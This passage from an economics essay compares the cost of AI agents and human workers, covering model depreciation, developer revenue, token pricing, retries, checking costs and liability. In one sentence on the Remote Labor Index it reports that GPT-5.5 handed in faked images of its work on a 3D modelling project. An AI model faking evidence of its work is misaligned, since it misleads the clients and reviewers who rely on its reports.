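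Even at that rate, the developer's know-how loses value much faster than the 16% to 22% a year that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes for research in the industries where AI developers would fall.

The undisclosed split between the two assets determines how fast a developer's spending loses value. The table shows the charge for a $500 million model under several assumptions. The figures exclude interest, which adds little over such short useful lives.

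| How the $500 million loses value | First-year charge | Second-year charge |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over six years, like many firms' servers | $83 million | $83 million |
| Evenly over five years, a common life for software | $100 million | $100 million |
| Evenly over the 16 months of service | $375 million | $125 million |
| With a version's revenue share (3.2 log points a year) | $480 million | $20 million |
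| With the capability carried forward (0.6 log points a year) | $226 million | $124 million |

If the version does a billion tasks in its first year, its training adds 10 cents to each task on the five-year schedule and 48 cents on the revenue-share schedule. The five-year schedule makes sense only for someone who expects to sell the same version for five years. For a developer, the right first-year charge is probably between $226 million and $480 million, depending on how much of the money bought know-how. By comparison, the first-year charge for the American degree is about $16,700, which is under 6% of the degree's cost.

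### How much a version has to earn

A developer recovers its training cost from what remains of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Zhang and colleagues write the condition for a single version as

margin × M × R ≥ C

C is the development cost, and the margin is the gross margin. R is the version's annual run-rate in its fourth week, or that week's revenue multiplied by 52. M converts R into the present value of the version's lifetime revenue. M depends on how fast the version's market share falls and how fast the market grows.

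Suppose a version earns $25 million in its fourth week, so R is $1.3 billion. If the market grows by 1.5 log points a year, M is 0.65 and the version's lifetime revenue is worth $845 million. A 60% margin leaves $507 million, just enough to repay a $500 million training run, which is roughly what Grok 4's cost. The next table uses Zhang and colleagues' interest rate of 10% to repeat the calculation for other growth rates, and for a total of $2 billion, which adds experiments costing three times as much as the run.

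| Yearly growth in market revenue | M | Run-rate needed to repay $500 million | Run-rate needed to repay $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $2.1 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 1 log point (2.7 times) | 0.53 | $1.6 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1.5 log points (4.5 times) | 0.65 | $1.3 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 2.53 log points (12.5 times), as on OpenRouter | 1.20 | $0.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

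The top row may be the most realistic. Zhang and colleagues divided developers' reported revenue among their model versions and found that the median version's lifetime revenue was 0.41 times its annualized fourth-week revenue, or about five months of sales at that pace.

A developer can spread the cost of one pretraining run over several versions, so no version has to meet these targets alone. The revenue also has to cover staff, sales and serving free users, which the margin leaves out.

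### Do today's prices repay training?

For ten model versions, Zhang and colleagues had estimates of both revenue and the cost of the final training run. At a 60% margin, lifetime revenue ranged from 0.1 to 28 times the cost of the run, with a median of 2.6, so some versions earned back their final run many times over and some never did. The cost estimates are rough and the sample is small, but error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

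The median version earns 2.6 times the cost of its final training run, but experiments cost several times as much as the final runs, so a typical version probably doesn't cover its share of the experiments' cost. A developer doesn't need every version to do so, because one that earns 28 times the cost of its final run can pay for the experiments behind several failures.

Using company totals avoids having to divide costs among model versions. Zhang and colleagues took the 2025 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and subtracted the cost of compute for serving customers and the year's loss in the value of the companies' models. The table gives the results before subtracting staff and all other costs.

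| Billions of dollars, 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All research compute builds versions | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| Half builds versions, half builds lasting capability | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| A tenth builds versions, the rest lasting capability | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| All of it loses value like ordinary software | +0.6 | +0.4 |

On these figures, neither company's 2025 prices quite covered the cost of training, and the shortfall disappears only if models last as long as ordinary software. OpenAI also served many people for free, and if the compute for those users counts as marketing, it has a surplus of $0.3 billion to $2.9 billion in the first three rows.

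In the first half of 2026, however, Anthropic's revenue exceeded all of its compute costs, including experiments for unreleased models, by $7.3 billion. That surplus was well above what it spent on research compute in the whole of 2025. Its prices were therefore high enough to repay the training behind the models it was selling, but in the third quarter its operating expenses exceeded revenue by about $0.6 billion.

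Both facts can be true because compute spending at the leading developers has been growing three- or fourfold a year, so one year's revenue can easily cover the previous year's training and still barely cover the next year's. By the formula for loss of share, a developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of that share in a year. Most of the research spending is therefore closer to the hours an accountant spends keeping up than to optional growth, and leaving it out would overstate the business's profitability. Unlike the accountant's hours, though, it costs more than the original training.

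An outsider estimating what AI work costs society should therefore not assume that prices are far below cost, at least at Anthropic. A developer with the same costs but a smaller share of customers could be losing a lot of money on every model.

### How national accounts would record it

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, propose separate accounts that count training a model as investment in "model capital". This extends a 2008 change to the international standard, which began to treat research and development as investment. American statisticians already count model development as investment, but Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, point out that the published categories combine it with other research and software, which makes it hard to see.

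Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all the data centres and AI laboratories in the United States sit on an island that buys its electricity and labour from the mainland. The island's output is what it sells plus what it invests in models, minus what it buys. For 2025 they estimate $110 billion of training compute and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $23 billion of electricity and labour gives an output of $251 billion. Researchers' pay cancels out because the island buys that labour from the mainland.

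No official source separates training from inference, so the estimate assumes that each takes half of the compute. The 2025 figures for research are 51% at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic, which makes the assumption reasonable for large developers.

The $110 billion is gross investment, which counts everything spent on training during the year and subtracts nothing for older models that lost their value. If spending grows steadily at a rate g and the asset loses value at a rate δ, both in log points, then

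net investment = gross investment × g / (g + δ)

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on training compute rose from $45 billion in 2024 to $110 billion in 2025, an increase of 0.89 log points. If all of the 2025 spending built model versions, which lose 3.2 log points of value a year, net investment was only about $24 billion. If it all built lasting capability, which loses 0.6 log points a year, net investment was about $65 billion. The 33% annual depreciation rate that American statisticians apply to software firms write for themselves would give about $75 billion.

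In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), the same two economists urge statistical agencies to start building such accounts now. The choice of depreciation rate would matter a good deal, because the accounts would still treat a nurse's training as consumption. If a country moved $1 billion from nursing schools to model training, its recorded investment would rise by $1 billion. A year later, at the software rate, the accounts would still value the model at about $670 million. By then most of its customers would probably have moved to a newer model, while nurses trained with the money would have had decades of work ahead of them.

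## Pricing one more piece of work

The cost of using a person's or a model's skill is easier to measure than the cost of creating it, because somebody pays it every month. But a wage covers perhaps half of what an employer spends on an hour of useful work, and a buyer can't tell from a model's advertised price how much text the model will process on a job.

### An hour of a person's work

For a person, the full cost is

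cost per productive hour = (salary + taxes and benefits + workspace + management) / (paid hours − time off − idle hours)

Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, puts the cost of a senior software engineer, including all overheads, at $224,000 a year. The table uses assumed amounts to show how such a total might break down.

| Cost to the employer | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Salary | 150,000 |
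| Payroll taxes, health insurance and pension | 37,500 |
| Desk, computer and software | 12,000 |
| A tenth of a manager who costs $245,000 | 24,500 |
| Total | 224,000 |

The salary covers 2,080 hours. Holidays, leave and sickness take about 280 of them, which leaves the 1,800 working hours used in the earlier examples. If meetings, training and waiting for colleagues take up a quarter of those, 1,350 hours are left for tasks. The salary alone is $72 per paid hour, but the engineer costs $108 per paid hour, $124 per hour at work and $166 per productive hour.

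The right hourly rate depends on how someone timed the task. If a repair takes an hour of uninterrupted work, it costs $166. If a manager instead divided a team's hours at work by the number of repairs it finished, the time per repair already includes idle time, so the rate should be $124 an hour. In either case, the salary already includes a return on the engineer's education, so there should be no separate charge for the degree.

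### A task done by a model

Developers charge one price for each token a model reads and a higher one for each token it writes. An agent also works in steps, and at every step the model reads the whole history of the job again. If the job starts with S tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds a more, then over n steps

tokens read = n × S + a × n × (n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a job's cost rises faster than its length. Most developers reduce this effect by charging less for text the model has already read. The next table assumes that a software repair starts with 10,000 tokens and that each step adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500. The assumed prices per million tokens are $3 for reading, $0.30 for re-reading and $15 for writing.

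| | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 1.96 million | 7.12 million |
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost without the discount | $6.18 | $21.96 |
| Cost with the discount | $1.13 | $3.19 |

Reading makes up nearly three quarters of the $1.13. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, mostly from 2025, on 500 real software problems. Reading accounted for most of the cost there too, even with the discount, and the agents used about a thousand times as many tokens as models do in a conversation about code.

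Running an AI agent's tools can cost more than the tokens it uses. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Running the experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. A software repair needs much less computer time, perhaps 20 cents' worth to run the tests.

Integration, the work of connecting a model to a company's systems, costs the same no matter how many tasks the model then does. The company in the earlier example paid $15,000 a year to adopt and check new versions. Spread over 10,000 repairs, that is $1.50 per repair.

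Suppose the repair would take the engineer an hour, at a cost of $166. The agent would cost $1.13 for tokens, 20 cents for tools and $1.50 for integration, or $2.83 in total. But somebody also has to explain the problem to the agent. If that takes the engineer ten minutes, it adds about $28, almost ten times the other costs combined. The total is then about $30, before any failed attempts or checking. A firm with only 500 such repairs a year would pay $30 per repair for integration, which would raise the total to about $59.

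An average like this is a poor guide to the cost of any single job. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each problem, and the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. More expensive runs were not much more accurate, and in many of them the agent kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Human judgments of difficulty also predict cost only weakly. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

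The models' forecasts of their own use were also poor and consistently too low. A small trial works better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used one 11-cent test run to predict what a new task would cost under other instructions and settings, with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the run. A buyer who wants a cost per task should probably run a sample of their own work and average the costs.

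### Cheaper ability, bigger bills

Zhang and colleagues used their marketplace data to estimate what buyers pay for a fixed level of ability, holding constant other features such as speed and the amount of text a model can take in. That price fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, a rate that halves it in under seven months. It fell mainly because new models offered more for the money, and price cuts had little effect. Developers changed a version's list price in only 3.5% of the weeks it was on sale, and when a heavily used version did change price, it was as likely to go up as down.

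If a company is satisfied with an agent's $1.13 repair and switches each year to the cheapest model that can match it, the same repair should therefore cost about 33 cents a year later. Few buyers do this. Most moved to better models instead of saving money, so the average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year. Over the same period, weekly use of the marketplace grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. Much of that growth came from new customers, but existing customers were also giving models longer jobs.

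METR (2026) distinguishes two measurements that help explain this. The first is the least money a model needs to reach a given score, and this kind of measurement shows rapid price falls. The second is the best score a model reaches when it can spend as much money as is useful. Developers mostly use the second to advertise their newest models.

The length of the jobs matters even more. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In METR's data, the time horizon of the leading AI agents has doubled about every three months since 2024, a pace that would increase it more than tenfold in a year. Suppose, to be cautious, that it grows only tenfold, that a company always gives its agents jobs at the limit of what they can do, that tokens grow in proportion to the length of the job, and that the price per token falls by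 17%. After a year, the average job would cost about eight times as much, but each hour of human work it replaces would cost 17% less.

### Do longer jobs cost more per hour?

That example assumed that tokens grow only in proportion to the length of the job. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argued in December 2025 that costs might grow faster than that. Ord took a METR chart of how agents' time horizons grow with the money they may spend, and calculated

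hourly cost = spending allowed per task / time horizon in hours

The hours are those a person would need, so the result is comparable with a wage. The human engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour at best, and a job eight times as long cost them about eight times as much. The agents' curves flattened out, meaning that extra spending added less and less to the length of job they could do. At their cheapest points, OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour and Grok 4 cost 40 cents. Near the limits of their ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and Grok 4 cost $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence of hourly costs rising exponentially, and that practical use would fall further behind what the time horizons suggest.

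Ord pointed out that the chart covered only a few models, and that METR had estimated prices for some OpenAI models from o1's prices. Because o1 was especially expensive, the true figures might be several times lower.

The bigger problem with the method, noted in replies to Ord, is that its formula uses the maximum spending allowed on each task instead of the typical cost. That maximum has to be high enough to cover tasks much longer than the time horizon, because successes on some of those tasks lengthen the horizon. Dividing it by the shorter horizon overstates the cost per hour. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successful attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, under 1% of what an engineer would cost at $120 an hour. Across successive leading models, successes near the time horizon have cost about 3% as much as human work, with no upward trend. Time horizons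 also grow almost as quickly if each task's budget is capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

These lower figures seem closer to what a buyer would pay, but they rely on estimated token prices and mostly describe successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper. The human figure in the ratio is probably too high for many firms. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its task lengths reflect skilled people who are new to the project, much like a freelancer or a new hire. An engineer who has worked on the same software for years would often be quicker.

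Ord's worry has better support in open-ended work, where spending more always gains a little more. METR's small-language-model test is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors told METR that each further 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents with budgets of around $10,000 each and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which people are better value than agents.

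The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved training time by about 1% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimates that people would have needed under $4,000 to match Opus 4.8's gain. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, then kept spending for little further gain.

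METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The setup was also wasteful, since each agent had a set of expensive chips running the whole time. The trial left out newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and tested agents working alone. A person who takes over when an agent stops making progress would probably do better than a person or an agent working alone.

### Has AI become more expensive than staff?

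In April 2026, Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* reported that some companies were spending more on AI than on salaries. Its main evidence was a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, that on one team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." Other outlets repeated the claim and added examples.

| Report | What the number measures | What is missing |
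|---|---|---|
| Compute costs more than staff on Catanzaro's team | All the compute one research group uses | The share that goes on AI doing the staff's own kind of work |
| Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within months | Spending compared with a forecast | Payroll, and the work that engineers finished |
| Some individuals' bills exceed $150,000 a month | The heaviest users | How much of the output anyone needed |
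| The top 1% of firms spend $7,500 a month per employee | The average bill at extreme firms | How much more those firms produce |

Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its compute probably includes training models and running experiments. Its compute bill exceeds its payroll because compute is its research equipment, just as an astronomy group's telescope costs more than its astronomers. Tunguz's estimate that Anthropic spends 2.3 times its payroll on compute also doesn't isolate the cost of using AI to do a piece of work, because that compute trains the company's models and serves its customers.

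In *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’*, Rogelberg (2026) cited as support a 2024 MIT study that found automation made economic sense in only 23% of the jobs where vision is a main part of the work. That study priced computer vision systems, so it is weak evidence about coding agents two years later.

The $150,000 bills do involve agents. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes engineers competing to use the most tokens, and quotes one in Stockholm who probably spends more than a salary on Anthropic's Claude. More recently, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that AI researchers were running up bills of up to $23,000 a day, while an engineer costs about $1,000 per working day.

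None of these numbers is a cost per task, because

AI bill = number of tasks × cost per task

and a bill can rise because agents do more, because each task costs more, or because people ask for work that nobody uses. At $1.33 for tokens and tools, $7,500 a month would buy about 5,600 of the repairs priced above, or 300 every working day. No employee could describe that many problems, let alone check the results. The money must therefore be going on much longer jobs, dearer models or waste, and the bill can't tell us how much on each.

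Some of it was surely waste, because employers were rewarding people for using AI. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards, and Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T now limit how much AI their staff can use.

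AI pricing has also changed, with usage-based charges replacing fixed licences (Daly, 2026, *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*). Under a fixed licence, an extra task costs the customer nothing, so employees get used to giving the AI many tasks. When the developer starts charging by the token, the customer's bill jumps even if the tasks and compute stay the same.

A better test for an employer is whether output rises by at least the same percentage as total cost. For an engineer who costs $224,000, Uber's new limit of $1,500 a month comes to $18,000 a year, so spending the full amount pays for itself if the engineer gets 8% more accepted work done. At $7,500 a month, the engineer would need to get 40% more done, which is difficult but possible at a firm whose engineers each direct several agents.

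Very few firms are anywhere near that level. The data come from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, and *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) gives the median as $11.38. Tunguz treats almost the same figures as spending per engineer. If they are averages over all staff, and engineers do nearly all the spending, then the AI bill per engineer exceeds the engineer's full cost at any top firm where engineers make up less than 40% of employees. So the April claim may well be true of some engineering departments. *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, 2026) reports a forecast that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. Even then, AI could still be the cheaper way to write each piece of software.

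### When there is more work to do

An engineer with a free afternoon can do one more repair at almost no extra cost, because the firm pays the salary anyway. When the engineer is busy, the repair costs either overtime or the work it displaces. Overtime at one and a half times the $72 salary rate is $108 an hour, plus payroll tax, though many salaried engineers get no overtime pay. This is less than the $166 average because the desk, the manager and the health insurance cost no more when the engineer works longer. But people can only work so many extra hours before they tire and make mistakes.

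After that the firm has to hire, and it can't easily hire someone for only the hours it needs. If it needs 400 more hours a year and recruits a full-time engineer, each of those hours costs $560 unless the engineer has other useful work to do in the remaining time. Recruiting also takes months and costs money.

A customer buying AI work has a much simpler cost curve. The ten-thousandth repair costs the same in tokens as the first, and the customer pays nothing in a week with no repairs. Large customers may negotiate discounts.

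The developer is responsible for matching supply to demand. When demand exceeds what its long-term contracts cover, it pays a premium for chips, as Anthropic did on $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

Anthropic hasn't published the premium it paid for short-term capacity over long contracts, but those ratios allow a rough guess. At 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the quarter's compute would have cost about $3.3 billion, or $1.7 billion less than it did. If the premium explains the whole difference, it was about 50%. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue, and adjusting for that lowers the premium to about 40%. The true figure could be lower if Anthropic also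 expanded its research, or higher if its models became cheaper to run.

Customers don't see this premium directly because list prices rarely move, so the price of an extra task can be below what it costs the developer when chips are scarce. The price can also be above that cost when demand falls. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to years of spending while its customers can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic would be like the employer with an idle engineer, and one more task would cost it little beyond the electricity.

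## Adding failed attempts, checking and liability

A wage or a token bill pays for attempts, and some attempts fail. Somebody also has to tell the good ones from the bad ones, and a few bad ones get through anyway. The full cost is

cost per accepted task = (c + v) / p + e × L

Here c is the cost of one attempt, v is the cost of checking it, and p is the chance that it passes. The last term covers hidden errors, where e is the chance that an accepted task contains one and L is the loss it causes. The formula divides by p because the expected number of attempts is 1/p. There is always a first attempt, a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1/p.

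Suppose an AI agent's attempt at a report costs $4, a person spends $15 worth of time checking it, and half of the attempts pass. An accepted report then costs $19 / 0.5 = $38, of which checking is $30. If 2% of accepted reports contain an undetected error that costs $500, the average cost per accepted report rises to $48.

If the developer halved its price, this buyer would save $4 a report, which pays for about a minute and a half of reading by an engineer who costs $166 an hour. Halving the checking time would save $15, and raising the pass rate to 80% would save about $14. Checking costs more than running the model whenever v is larger than c, whatever the pass rate, because failed attempts raise both costs by the same factor.

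### One repair, done by a person or an agent

The formula works for people too. For the software repair that takes an engineer an hour, a colleague's quarter-hour review adds $41.50, and if nine repairs in ten pass, the formula gives $231. That is slightly too high, because an engineer whose work fails a review usually fixes it instead of starting again. If each fix takes 12 minutes and needs another review, the repair costs about $216 on average.

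Each attempt by the agent costs $1.33 for tokens and tools. With the same review and a pass rate of one half, an accepted repair costs about $86, of which $2.66 is for running the agent. Explaining the problem and integrating the agent add $29, bringing the total to $115. The firm pays that $29 once per repair, regardless of the number of attempts.

If automatic tests stop four of every five bad attempts before review, the reviewer reads 1.2 attempts per accepted repair instead of two, and the total falls from $115 to $82. Even without the tests, the engineer is cheaper only if each of the agent's accepted repairs carries about $100 more in expected losses than the engineer's, such as an extra 1% chance of a $10,000 outage.

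A buyer can also decide how much to check. Write q for the share of attempts that are right and d for the share of wrong ones that the checker catches, and assume that the checker never rejects good work. Then

p = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)

e = (1 − q)(1 − d) / p

Without a check, every attempt passes and e is 1 − q. In the report example, where half of the attempts are right and a checker catches 95% of the rest, checking is worthwhile once an error costs more than about $71. If the model improves until 95% of attempts are right, the threshold rises to about $337. As models improve, it therefore makes sense to stop checking work whose errors cost little and keep checking the rest.

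### When trying again doesn't help

The 1/p in the formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, which can be far from true. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short questions that most people find easy but that at least one model had got wrong, and ran 18 models on each question six times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model, was right 74.8% of the time. If every try had that chance on every question, four tries would produce at least one right answer 99.6% of the time. The actual figure was 85.4%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, four tries raised the figure only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

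It is usually better to stop after a try or two and give the task to a person. If the person's work costs H, the expected cost of trying the agent once is

c + v + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H whenever c + v is less than p × H, even when p is very low.

### How often AI work passes

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, so p is one half by definition. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. An engineer would cost about $4,500 for that long. If the attempt cost $100 and an engineer could check the result in three hours, trying the agent would cost about $600, far less than the $2,250 it would save on average by succeeding half the time. An agent can therefore fail often on long tasks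 and still be worth trying, if its work is quick to check. The horizon doesn't include the cost of human review, since software can score these tasks.

Time horizons also slightly understate how long tasks take people, because METR measures human time only from successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, the effect of dividing human time by a pass rate of roughly 70% to 80%.

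A model won't necessarily succeed at nearly all tasks much shorter than its horizon. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty. So splitting work into smaller pieces for an agent may not raise p much, and each piece still needs a check.

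The pass rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents do on the company's own research. They handled 79% of checks on training runs, Udinmwen reports, and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If retries were independent, a reviewer would read about 1.3, 2.2 and 4 attempts per success on these three kinds of work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing against fast AI forecasts, but the gap is also a reason for caution when taking p from a benchmark.

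On work that needs judgement, the success rate p can be zero, and then no price per attempt is low enough to make up for the failures. For example, METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes closer to measuring what a client buys. It consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. In July, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 16.1% of the projects it attempted, up from a best score of 2.5%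 when the index appeared in October 2025.

The projects were worth about $600 each on average, so under the rule above, trying the agent first is worthwhile if the attempt and check cost less than about $97 in total. Fable 5's budget of up to $150 per project is above that limit. A client who spent $40 on the attempt and $25 worth of time checking it would save about $32 per project, or less if the agent succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. The 16.1% success rate relies on human judgement but doesn't include the cost of the judges' time.

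The index's makers tried using AI judges to check the work. 新智元 reports that judges tuned on older models overrated the newer GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. If they accepted nearly three times as many projects as people did, more than 60% of the accepted work was bad, which would be an unacceptably high e. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 handed in faked images of its work, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

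In OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers 44 occupations, experienced professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. A model that wins or ties half of these comparisons might pass fewer than half of an employer's checks, because the employer could reject both versions. The win rate also doesn't count the time professionals spend reading the work, although OpenAI separately estimated how review and rework would reduce the savings from using a model.

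Epoch AI tested models against the standards it sets for its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including those two newer ones, met the employee standard. A model can therefore score 65% with a pass rate near zero. Using it could still save money if a person can finish its work in less time than doing the whole job would take.

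METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) includes people's time. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to speed up a program using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and counted their active hours, which would include any time they spent checking. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. At $166 an hour, Fable 5 saved about $600 of human time, so a buyer could pay several hundred dollars more to use it on that task and still save money.

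### Faults that copies share

Kelly and colleagues also tested consistency by grouping their questions into families of four close variants and asking how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families.

Many model errors are the same mistake repeated. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, then at 97.8% accuracy it would get 16 right answers in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Different companies' models also fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants together drew 11.

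*CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well or badly on the same experiments. Switching to another developer's model is therefore a weaker safeguard against errors than it would be if the models' failures were unrelated.

In one survey test in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to reworded questions about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. These were opinion questions, so the result is evidence that models are consistent, but little evidence that they are right.

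Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors together miss 1%, but if the second is a copy of the first and repeats its mistakes, the pair may still miss nearly 10%. A person is a better second reader of a model's work than a copy of the model is, because people and models find different things hard. Kelly and colleagues' human testers did worst on logic and best on images, and the models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A model should also be a good second reader of a person's work, because the best models now make fewer mistakes than a single person, who got 90.8% of the final starting questions right.

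(Another model graded the models' answers against known solutions, so the models' scores include no human review. A person graded the human testers' answers.)

Shared faults also change the pattern of losses. Suppose a firm processes 10,000 invoices a year, each with a 1% chance of an error that costs $1,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the firm will usually have 80 to 120 a year. If they all come from one fault, such as misreading a new tax rule, the firm may lose nothing for 99 years and $10 million in the hundredth. The formula gives the same cost in both cases, but a small firm might not survive the second. But once someone finds a shared fault, they know where to look for the other errors it caused.

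Work is easier to check when the worker admits to being unsure. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so a buyer can't yet treat doubt as a reliable sign of a wrong answer.

### Who pays when accepted work is wrong

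L is the whole loss, but the buyer may not bear all of it. Employers are generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause at work, so hiring someone doesn't shift the loss to anyone else, but buying from an outside professional can. Many accountants and architects carry insurance against their own mistakes and recover the premium through their fees, so a client who adds the insured part of e × L to the fee counts it twice.

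Suppose an accountant charges $400 for a tax return and has insurance that covers any mistake. An AI service charges $20, but its contract limits damages to the price paid, as software contracts often do. If a mistake costs $5,000, the client bears nearly all of it, so the AI is cheaper for the client only if its error rate is below about 7.6%. Any time the client spends checking the return would lower that threshold. A comparison of costs to society counts the full loss from either the accountant's or the AI's mistakes, whoever pays for it.

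A firm can't easily avoid liability by blaming its AI system. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Developers may face more claims in Europe, where a new product liability directive treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. But the directive protects individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so an employer that loses money on a faulty report still has to rely on its contract.

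Licensing sets a minimum for v. Where the law requires a doctor to sign a prescription or an engineer to sign drawings, the cost of an accepted task includes that person's time, however good the model becomes. The signer also risks losing the licence and will want to be paid for that risk. If the firm presses the signer to work faster, the recorded v falls, but e probably rises. The threat of losing a licence or a job gives people a reason to ask before guessing. That threat doesn't apply to a model, though its developer can lose customers.

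Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a regular premium, roughly e × L plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, so faults shared by many customers are a problem for them. One flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of firms in the same month. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI errors from ordinary business policies, and a buyer with such a policy should include the full e × L in the comparison.

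### Handing over part of the job

So far we have compared a person and an agent each doing the whole task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree, where a firm chooses how accurate a system to pay for and a person does the work the system leaves over.

One approach uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, to estimate how much work is left for the person. Choosing among eight equally likely categories takes three bits. If a system narrows the choice to two equally likely categories, one bit remains, so by this measure the person's work on that decision falls by two thirds. Accuracy gets steadily more expensive because each further improvement takes a larger increase in data and computing than the last.

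A simplified version with invented numbers shows why stopping partway can be cheapest. A person does a task for $100,000 a year. A system handles all but a share ε of the cases and leaves those to the person, and halving ε quadruples the system's yearly cost:

total cost = $400 / ε² + $100,000 × ε

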